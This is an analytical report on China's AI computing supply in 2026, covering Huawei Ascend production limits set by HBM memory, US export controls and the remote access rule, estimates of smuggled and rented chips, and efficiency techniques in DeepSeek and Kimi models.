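Packaging is the last stage, so failures there waste parts that already passed their tests. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work. At the illustrative defect density, 55 of every 100 logic dies for the 950 would work, enough for 27 pairs and, after packaging losses, about 22 finished chips. At CXMT's yields, 20 to 30 of every 100 attempted HBM3E stacks would work. A 950DT needs four stacks, so those would be enough for only four to six finished chips after packaging losses.

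China is fairly strong in packaging. Its companies have decades of experience in chip assembly, and most of the bonding equipment falls outside the export controls. Packaging could become a bigger problem as Huawei tries to fit more silicon into each package to make up for SMIC's low transistor density. Epoch AI's forecasts assume that memory remains the limit through 2028. If packaging or logic dies turn out to be scarcer than memory, its figures for domestic production become upper bounds.

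### Why the Ascend 950 comes in two versions

Huawei has responded to the memory shortage by making two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic dies but different memory. It designed the 950PR for prefill (reading the input) and the 950DT for decode (writing the answer) and training.

| | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,000 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Memory | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 96 or 144 GB of HBM |
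| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB a second | 4 TB a second |
| Operations per byte needed to keep the chip busy | 625 | 250 |
| Availability | From early 2026 | From the fourth quarter of 2026 |

The 950PR uses memory that Huawei calls HiBL 1.0, and Huawei hasn't said who makes it. Epoch AI thinks it resembles LPDDR, a type of memory found in phones that is cheaper and slower than HBM and that CXMT already makes in large quantities. A purported photograph of the chip supports this, because the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

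Slower memory does little harm during prefill, which easily reaches 625 operations per byte on a long input. Decode is usually limited by memory bandwidth, so the 950DT can produce up to 2.5 times as many tokens as the 950PR in that stage. To reserve scarce HBM for decode, an operator with both chips can run prefill on 950PRs and then send the KV cache (the stored results of reading the input) over the network to 950DTs.

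How well the split works depends on what people use AI for. The 950PR is well suited to reading long new documents. It is less suited to coding agents, because most of the text they send is already cached and skips prefill. An operator can still use a 950PR for decode, but much of its arithmetic capacity will be idle.

At September's prices, buyers pay about 170,000 yuan ($25,000) more for a 950DT than for a 950PR. The logic is the same, so most of that gap presumably reflects the memory. Epoch AI assumed the 950DT would sell for about $20,000, at which it would match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. At its actual price of more than $37,000, it offers only about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

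### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimated the 1.5 million Ascends by adding up the memory available from each source and matching it to the chips that can use it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from chip specifications, because Epoch AI publishes only the total of 880,000 H100-equivalents. The final column converts to H100-equivalents using memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. Figures are rounded.

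| Chip | Units | Source of memory | H100-equivalents, by arithmetic | H100-equivalents, by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 | 360,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 340,000 | 410,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 120,000 | 290,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 | 100,000 |
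| **Total** | **1,500,000** | | **880,000** | **1,150,000** |

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026 by the same estimate, four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful on average, which brings its total to 23 million H100-equivalents. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6%.

Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei could make 240,000 950DTs in 2026 with domestic HBM alone. These would have about 0.5% of the arithmetic capacity of Nvidia's output and 1.4% of its memory bandwidth. The bandwidth gap is narrower because Nvidia has raised its chips' arithmetic speed faster than their bandwidth. Huawei's whole output, including the 950PRs and the chips with foreign memory, would have 5% to 6% of the bandwidth of Nvidia's and less than 4% of the arithmetic capacity. Bandwidth is usually the better guide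 for decode, so the standard comparison by arithmetic capacity makes Huawei's position look somewhat worse than it is for running chatbots and agents.

The figure for domestic HBM can also understate how many chips Huawei could make without foreign memory, because it leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese too. The 950PR and the version with domestic HBM together account for 990,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than half of Huawei's output measured by arithmetic performance. If smuggling ended completely, Huawei would therefore still have a substantial supply of AI chips, but three-quarters of them would be 950PRs, which have slow memory.

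### Which forecasts held?

With the year not yet over, there is no full count of 2026 shipments. The forecasts differ widely.

| Source | Date | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs from CXMT's HBM; under 1 million Ascends without more foreign HBM |
| McGuire | December 2025 | 1 million chips in the median case, 2 million in the aggressive case |
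| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips |

Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. This closely matches Epoch AI's total but is only limited support for it, because half of that total comes from another press report, about Huawei's plan to ship 750,000 950PRs.

SemiAnalysis correctly predicted in 2025 that HBM would limit Huawei's chip production from the end of that year. The rising prices, the smuggling and the split product line all support this. SemiAnalysis's forecast for the number of chips with CXMT's memory is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, although the two forecasts assume different chips.

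SemiAnalysis also expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, which appears to be wrong. Huawei says it shipped 805,000 in 2025. SemiAnalysis considered memory such as LPDDR unsuitable for serving leading language models at scale, but Huawei seems to have designed half of its 2026 output around it. The HBM stockpile also lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected.

Some of the disagreement is over how many chips China made in 2025. McGuire cites a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 AI chips for the whole country and attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis's own figure, from Patel and colleagues, was 805,000, and Epoch AI's is 800,000. McGuire used 800,000 only as an aggressive assumption, so his forecasts probably started from too low a base. His comparison of Huawei with Nvidia has held up better. He put Huawei's 2026 output at under 3%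 of Nvidia's computing power in the median case and about 4% in the aggressive one, and Epoch AI's estimate falls between the two.

Huawei reported that customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes built from 910C chips by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A supernode is a group of chips wired together to work as one machine, and the full-size version contains 384. If all the supernodes were full size, they would hold more than 384,000 chips. That total would fit the higher estimates for 2025 better than the Commerce Department's figure, unless Huawei made a large share of the chips in 2026.

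The evidence on the 950 is weaker. In October, Jiemian News quoted Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, as saying that the volume of 950PRs on the market was "not large". He didn't give a number, but the remark fits poorly with a plan to ship 750,000 in 2026. Xu also said that supernodes with the 950DT were still in testing and would ship in volume around the end of 2026 or early 2027, so many of the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate may be of little use to AI users until 2027. The 1.5 million figure now looks more like an upper estimate of Huawei's 2026 deliveries than a midpoint.

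Xu said Huawei supplies as many chips as it can produce and still falls far short of Chinese demand. He expected supply and demand to balance worldwide around 2029 and somewhat later in China. Huawei has an interest in presenting its products as sold out, but the price rises make his claim of a shortage credible. Xu attributed the shortage to the industry worldwide being unprepared for such fast growth, but acknowledged that China's manufacturing processes limit Huawei's individual chips.

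### Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for roughly 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce. If that share holds in 2026, all Chinese designers will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5% of Nvidia's output.

Cambricon, a Beijing company, is Huawei's most prominent rival. Its next flagship, known as the 690, has been in mass production since early 2026, according to a note by the broker Sealand Securities in Guancha's *Huawei, Cambricon and others reported to raise AI chip prices*. The note describes a chip with two logic dies, more than 700 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 196 GB of HBM3. It would count as about 0.7 of an H100-equivalent, more than either version of the Ascend 950. But it would need as much HBM as two of the smaller 950DTs, which together would count as a full H100-equivalent. Cambricon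 hadn't formally launched the chip by September, when customers were already seeing quotes 20% to 30% higher than two months before.

Smaller companies also supply large AI services. Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai designer, doubled its planned 2026 deliveries to ByteDance from 50,000 chips to 100,000, one source told Reuters. It also gave ByteDance chips it had set aside for its own use. ByteDance buys more from Huawei and Cambricon than from Iluvatar CoreX. Iluvatar CoreX's chips are mainly for inference, Guancha reported, so counting only Huawei's Ascend chips would miss a real part of the supply for everyday AI use.

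Alibaba and Baidu design AI chips and run AI services. Epoch AI lists both among the companies increasing production and competing with Huawei for Chinese HBM, but doesn't estimate how many chips they make. It assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as these rivals grow.

This competition affects each company's output more than China's total. While HBM is the limit, a stack that goes to Cambricon or Alibaba is one fewer for Huawei, and the national total changes only to the extent that some chip designs use the memory better than others. The same is true of wafers if SMIC's capacity becomes tight. Huawei is building its own chip factories, which could free capacity at SMIC for Cambricon and others, but more logic dies would add little to national output without more memory.

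### After the stockpile

More than 500,000 of the Ascend chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate depend on foreign HBM, and these chips supply about 44% of the total memory bandwidth. Most of that HBM comes from a stockpile that Huawei can't replace. In 2027, Huawei will have to rely on CXMT, smugglers and slower memory.

SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's HBM production will rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these estimates in its model. The table shows what Nvidia's output would be, as a multiple of what Huawei could make with domestic HBM alone, if CXMT expands at this rate.

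| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Arithmetic speed per GB of HBM | 2.7 | 9 |
| **Total arithmetic speed** | **about 200** | **about 100** |
| Bandwidth per GB of HBM | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71** | **32** |

By 2028 Huawei would have far more memory, but SMIC's less advanced process would limit how much computing power Huawei could pair with each gigabyte. Lithography controls would then matter more than they do now. Domestic HBM would support about 1 million H100-equivalents that year measured by computing power, or 2.8 million measured by memory bandwidth.

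For everyday AI use, the change in absolute supply matters more than the ratio to Nvidia. The bandwidth of chips with domestic HBM would grow about ninefold in two years, though Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia. These forecasts assume that CXMT expands as planned and improves its yields, which are still low at 20% to 30% for HBM3E.

Huawei is speeding up its product schedule. Yang Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Wang Tao speaks at Huawei Connect 2026* that the company now plans to have the Ascend 960DT ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter. The faster schedule doesn't increase the supply of memory, and the plan to use South Korean HBM in the 960DT suggests that Huawei doesn't expect CXMT to supply enough by then.

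Huawei could make more chips with more smuggled HBM, but the memory would be very expensive. In one of Epoch AI's scenarios, Huawei obtains ten times as much HBM from smugglers in 2028 as from domestic makers, a flow that Epoch AI considers implausibly large. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, roughly 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and several times more at the prices that the Shenzhen broker quoted.

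Huawei's longer-term plan for getting around the lithography controls is to stack logic dies vertically, which it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone processors in 2026 and plans the first LogicFolding Ascend chip for 2030. The Ascend chip comes later because of yield. In Epoch AI's example, a small phone die has a 70% yield, so about half of all two-die stacks would have two working dies. For 800 mm² dies, the share would be between 1% and 2%, before any losses from bonding.

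Patel and colleagues give the most direct estimate of how much the memory shortage limits Huawei's output. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the advanced logic dies that Chinese factories could produce, but only 300,000 with CXMT's memory alone. The 5 million is a ceiling, because making that many would leave no advanced wafers for phones or for Huawei's rivals. It also assumes that Huawei could buy the memory during a global shortage. But even a fraction of that increase would be large compared with the 1.5 million chips that Huawei is likely to make at most.

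## Which foreign chips can Chinese AI services still use?

Chinese AI services can keep using the foreign chips they have already bought legally, but very few new ones now reach them through legal sales. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping the H200, the most powerful chip it had a licence to sell in China, and the United States began restricting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled chips are the other main source, and estimates of their number differ severalfold.

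### How the H20 stayed on sale

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first limited sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. The controls covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and based the controls on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by the die's area in square millimetres.

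Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under the new limits. Its TPP is 2,368, and the controls would have applied at 2,400. Its performance density is about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for slower chips. Neither limit covered memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 more memory bandwidth than an H100 and still sell it freely.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth, TB a second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 96 GB |
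| H100 | 15,832 | 3.4 | 80 GB |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 141 GB |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 | 96 or 144 GB |

Somala argued for banning the H20 because the rules were letting through a strong inference chip on the grounds that it was a weak training chip. The main counterargument was that Chinese customers who couldn't buy from Nvidia would buy from Huawei, which would use the extra revenue to improve its products. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a later version of this view, that conceding a market the size of China makes no strategic sense. The argument is weaker when Huawei already sells everything it can make, because extra orders then raise its prices more than its output.

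In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth, so the government had started to control finished chips by memory bandwidth, which matters most in decode. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August it asked for 15% of the sales revenue. By then Chinese regulators had raised doubts about the chip's security and were discouraging companies from buying it. In spring 2026 Nvidia was shipping neither the H20 nor the H200 to China, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*.

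The H20s that arrived before the ban are still useful. Every 100,000 of them have the arithmetic speed of only 15,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 120,000. National totals in H100-equivalents are based on arithmetic speed, so they understate how much the H20s can do for chatbots and agents.

### The H200 and its two sets of conditions

US President Donald Trump said after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, officials consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB a second. BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of such chips.

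The seller has to vet its customers, list the companies that will use the chips remotely and have the chips tested in the United States. It can't send China more than half the volume it ships to American customers. The H200 is made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so each chip has to pass through the United States on its way to China, and the US government charges a 25% tariff on it there.

McGuire objected that the H200 was far better for training than any other chip available in China. He also pointed out that it contains HBM3E, a memory that the United States bans from sale to China on its own. The H200 has 6.7 times the arithmetic speed of the H20, which helps with prefill and training, but only 20% more memory bandwidth, so the gain for everyday inference is smaller than the difference in speed suggests. Its larger memory also lets an operator decode more conversations at once.

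US approval did not quickly lead to deliveries. In the spring, Washington required Chinese customers to use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing had told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, Tom's Hardware reported. No shipment could meet both conditions, and no H200s were delivered. Nvidia said in its annual filing that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market. By mid-July, Washington had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

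Beijing had another reason to be reluctant about H200 imports besides protecting Huawei's sales. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Emerging Technology Observatory's review of the Chinese debate, describes a worry that companies would build their services around the chip and Washington would then cut off the supply. Supporters of imports could answer that the chips would be useful until then. Beijing compromised by allowing small numbers in.

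The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Hong Kong was probably chosen because chips can be stored there without breaking either government's rules. US export rules treat it as part of China, but Beijing doesn't count it as part of the mainland.

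### How many H200s arrived?

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping them to China and that its forecast for the next quarter included no such sales. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". This suggests that politics influenced the decision, though it is unclear which government's.

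Kress didn't say how many chips were sold or at what price. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 to 95,000 H200s. The true number could be lower, because the revenue may include other equipment. Reuters' sources said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. If "several" means four to eight, the total is 40,000 to 80,000, which roughly fits the revenue.

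Many more H200s, around 600,000, were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports, according to the same report. At the assumed price they would be worth $15 billion to $21 billion, at least six times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, so Nvidia can't have booked most of them as sales in that period. Nvidia or its distributors may still own them, or the report may overstate the number.

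If the figure is right, the Hong Kong stock would have about two-thirds of the arithmetic capacity of all the Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, and about three-quarters of their memory bandwidth. Running it would take roughly 840 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its share of the server and cooling. The mainland could supply that much power far more easily than Hong Kong could.

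Sales could resume now that Jensen Huang, who lobbied for the H200 licences, is back as Nvidia's chief executive. He resigned in November and had returned by 4 December. But in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) do not expect the earlier arrangement to return, because the US government hardened its policy while he was away.

### Renting chips abroad before November 2026

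Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore import Nvidia's best chips legally and rent them to a company in Beijing.

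Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that Washington may have left rental open on purpose. Rental let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept them as customers of American suppliers, and gave them access that Washington could withdraw later. BIS could also set conditions on remote use in its export licences, but had rarely done so.

A Chinese company could not avoid the rules by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that such subsidiaries had needed licences since November 2023, wherever they operated. A Chinese tenant could, however, use chips owned by a Singaporean company.

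### What the remote access rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November. The rule was issued in BIS's name, but BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026) that they had never seen BIS issue a rule it hadn't written.

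Whoever supplies the chips must get the licence, not the Chinese tenant. An exporter needs one if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre imports chips for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese tenant, its owner or operator must then apply. BIS will decide applications case by case.

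"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The limit is the same number of H200s, even though they have about 40% more memory bandwidth, because the threshold again measures only arithmetic performance. A few hundred newer chips, such as the B300, are enough to reach it. By comparison, Ant Group's agent platform uses more than 10,000 GPUs. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, expects the threshold to cover almost any AI data centre.

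An operator can't escape the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which are sites whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. The definition seems to leave more room for inference than for training. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips in constant communication. Chatbot requests are independent, so a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and send a share of its users to each. BIS might still treat those sites as linked if the company's software balances the load between them.

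Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Operators may find it hard to judge their position, because the rule also makes claims about whether earlier deployments were legal, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January, so details could change.

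The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media feeds. This should protect much of the computing behind TikTok outside China. A chatbot in the same app would presumably still count towards the limit. Enforcement could be difficult because operators can switch a GPU between recommendations and a language model.

A second licence requirement now covers advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to China. It applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

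The export controls have a large gap inside the United States itself. A sale to a company operating in the country isn't an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so BIS has few tools to restrict it, as the Carnegie Endowment noted. Nanos and colleagues write that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The companies would need American land, power and political tolerance, and any later US law could apply to the chips.

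### Does the rule separate inference from training?

The licence requirement applies to both training and inference. BIS summarises the rule as a way to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models, but its detailed explanation refers to computing power for the "training or running" of such models. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s to answer users' questions falls under the same requirement as one that rents them to train a model. Officials could favour inference when they decide on individual applications, but the threshold doesn't require them to.

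The effects on training and inference may still differ because of where the users are. Garcia Herrero expects China to lose mainly training capacity. A company can train a model in Malaysia and use it anywhere, but a service for people in China must also follow Chinese rules on data and online services. Overseas capacity is better suited to serving a Chinese company's foreign users. Losing that capacity could hurt users in China indirectly if the company moved its training or foreign traffic back to chips at home.

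The market reacted before BIS had time to decide many applications. Nvidia warned customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). It also told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz cited by Nanos and colleagues, who add that banks reportedly put loans for related projects on hold. By 25 November, the rent for B300s in Asia was falling and data centres there were looking for customers in the United States (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). New capacity can also lower rents, but the search for American customers suggests that operators expect to lose Chinese ones.

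The policy could change with relations between the US and China. Their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, and Garcia Herrero notes that China's hold on rare earths and other critical minerals gives it considerable leverage in the talks.

### Estimates of chips owned, rented and smuggled

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the computing power available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Most of this comes from Chinese chips and capacity rented abroad, and the rest from legal imports and smuggled chips. The total would equal about 14% of the article's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents from the leading chip designers worldwide, with a range of 9% to 24%.

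The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited by Garcia Herrero, puts rented capacity at 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and up to 32% by 2027, presumably assuming that rental would continue. Two-thirds of the overseas demand goes to Southeast Asia. Applying those shares to ChinaTalk's total gives about 640,000 H100-equivalents abroad, including 430,000 in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's range gives between 280,000 and 740,000 for Southeast Asia. These figures are only a guide to scale because the two estimates come from different models.

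Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of operating data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known Chinese owners or tenants. The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. Both figures cover data centres in general, including capacity used for ordinary storage and websites.

Smuggling is the most uncertain category. Epoch AI collected allegations of diverted chips from 2024 and 2025. These allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself. Epoch AI then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undiscovered cases. It also made a second estimate from the number of dealers in the Chinese market and the size of their transactions. The two estimates differ but overlap substantially.

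Nanos and colleagues put the restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts by late 2026, far above Epoch AI's figure. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about 1.1 million H100s. If the chips were all B300s, at roughly 2.2 kilowatts each and 2.5 times an H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed, they would equal 1.7 million H100s. The later date explains part of the gap, because shipments rose in 2026, according to the trade data.

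In customs data, China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of that gap comes from different recording methods and is not in itself evidence of illegal exports. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the server first, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's count. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone can export.

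Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines, and this is the stronger evidence. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight AI chips, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips, or between 220,000 and 550,000 H100-equivalents depending on the chip model. Outsiders can check the customs figures but not the larger total of 1.5 gigawatts, which SemiAnalysis bases partly on private data that it sells to clients.

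Smuggled chips probably add less to everyday AI services than one would expect from their number. Their owners can't rely on Nvidia for repairs or support, and running a large public service on them attracts more attention than using them in a private training cluster. They can still help users indirectly if companies use them for training and free legal chips for inference.

### A forecast for 2026 compared with events

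In early 2026 the blog The Substrate forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 B300s during the year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100s per B300, this is 800,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. In the forecast, most of this comes from legal H200 imports. The table compares the forecast for each of three channels with the evidence available in early December, in H100-equivalents.

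| Channel | Forecast share | Forecast amount | Evidence by December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200 imports | about 60% | 480,000 | about 70,000 to 95,000 sold; up to 600,000 more waiting in Hong Kong |
| Huawei's Ascend chips | about 25% | 200,000 | up to 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made illegally abroad | about 15% | 120,000 | perhaps 220,000 to 550,000 through Southeast Asia |

The forecast got the mix wrong, but its total may have been reasonable. The last column adds up to 1.2 million to 1.5 million without the Hong Kong stock, which is near the top of the forecast range. The real total is probably lower, because the Huawei figure is Epoch AI's estimate for the whole year and some of those chips will reach customers late or not until 2027.

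The largest error was on the H200, and a better estimate of Nvidia's supply wouldn't have prevented it. If the report from Hong Kong is right, Nvidia made enough chips to exceed the forecast, and the United States licensed sales to ten companies. The forecast was too high because Beijing refused to let most of the chips in. The mix of chips also affects how China can use its computing power. Under the forecast, Chinese companies could have trained and served models on hundreds of thousands of H200s with Nvidia's mature software. Instead, they received more Ascends than expected, about half of them 950PRs with slow memory.

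### Foreign companies that run Chinese models

Foreign cloud companies can run some Chinese models on their own Nvidia chips and sell access to them, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and others publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A chip shortage in China therefore has little effect on the speed or price a European developer gets from a Chinese model hosted in Frankfurt. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes growing use of open-weight models that need relatively little computing power.

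The remote access rule appears not to restrict this business in most cases. It depends on who receives the computing power, not who trained the model. A German company that runs Alibaba's Qwen for German customers isn't supplying computing power "to or for" a company with headquarters in China. The rule would probably apply if Alibaba paid the German company to serve Alibaba's own overseas customers. It is less clear whether it applies if a Chinese company buys a very large volume of tokens from the German one, because the rule also covers indirect access. In the five listed countries, a host from outside the United States needs a licence for its chips whichever model it runs.

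Foreign hosting does little for most people in China, who use AI mainly through domestic apps such as Doubao. China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to register with the authorities and follow its content rules. Hosting abroad can free some capacity at home, since foreign developers who use another company's servers place no load on DeepSeek's or Alibaba's. The saving looks small next to domestic demand. SUFE estimates that all the traffic on OpenRouter, including requests to American models, was only about 2% of China's total in March.

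## How far do more efficient models reduce the need for chips?

Chinese AI companies can't easily buy more foreign chips, but they can get more work out of the ones they have. The best-documented example is DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026. Before the final stages of training, it comes close on many tests to V4 Pro, DeepSeek's flagship from earlier in the year. It has a third as many parameters and, by DeepSeek's count, uses a quarter as many for each token (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). Such savings make a limited supply of chips go much further, but they haven't ended the shortage, because demand has grown faster and the largest models have become more demanding to run.

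### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model needs less arithmetic than an older, dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Mixture-of-experts models divide most of their parameters into small networks called experts, and a router in each layer picks a few of them for each token. In each layer of V4.1 Flash, the router picks six of 384 experts, and one additional expert processes every token.

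The model still has to hold all its experts in memory, because it may use any of them for the next token. The table shows how much memory the parameters would take at four bits each, the format DeepSeek uses for the experts in its V4 models. The figures for DeepSeek's models come from its two technical reports, the second of which is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Those for Kimi K2 and K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, come from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

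| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 142 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion in prefill, 16 billion in decode | 1.4% and 2.9% | 276 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 800 GB |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 520 GB |
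| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 1,400 GB |

An operator needs at least three H20s to hold one copy of V4.1 Flash and 15 to hold one copy of Kimi K3, not counting the memory needed to store conversations. A shortage of HBM therefore limits the deployment of these models more than one would expect from how little computation they need.

Mixture-of-experts models also save less memory bandwidth than arithmetic in a busy service. For a single conversation, the chip fetches only the six chosen experts in each layer, but different conversations need different experts. If the router spread tokens evenly, a batch of 64 conversations would use about 64% of a layer's experts at each step, and a batch of 256 would use 98%. With 256 conversations, the chip would fetch nearly the whole model, and each expert would serve only four tokens on average, whereas each parameter fetched in a dense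 model would serve all 256.

Operators deal with this by spreading the experts over many chips and pooling the traffic of thousands of users, which favours large services over small ones. The chips then have to exchange data constantly. DeepSeek wrote software that overlaps this communication with arithmetic, and tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The software ran general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives without the overlap.

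V4.1 Flash also halves the arithmetic for prefill. Its first 20 layers process the input and produce all the information about the text as a whole that the last 20 layers use, so only the last 128 input tokens go through those later layers. The model therefore uses 8 billion parameters per token to process input and 16 billion to generate output.

### Sparse attention and smaller KV caches

Attention is the step in which a model relates the current token to earlier ones, using the KV cache. In ordinary attention, each new token consults every earlier token, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Sparse attention limits how many earlier tokens the model consults. In half or so of its layers, V4 Flash does this in four steps:

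1. It merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one.
2. A small, cheap component called an indexer scores how relevant each merged entry is to the current token.
3. The layer consults only the 512 entries with the highest scores.
4. It also consults the latest 128 tokens in full, since nearby words usually matter most.

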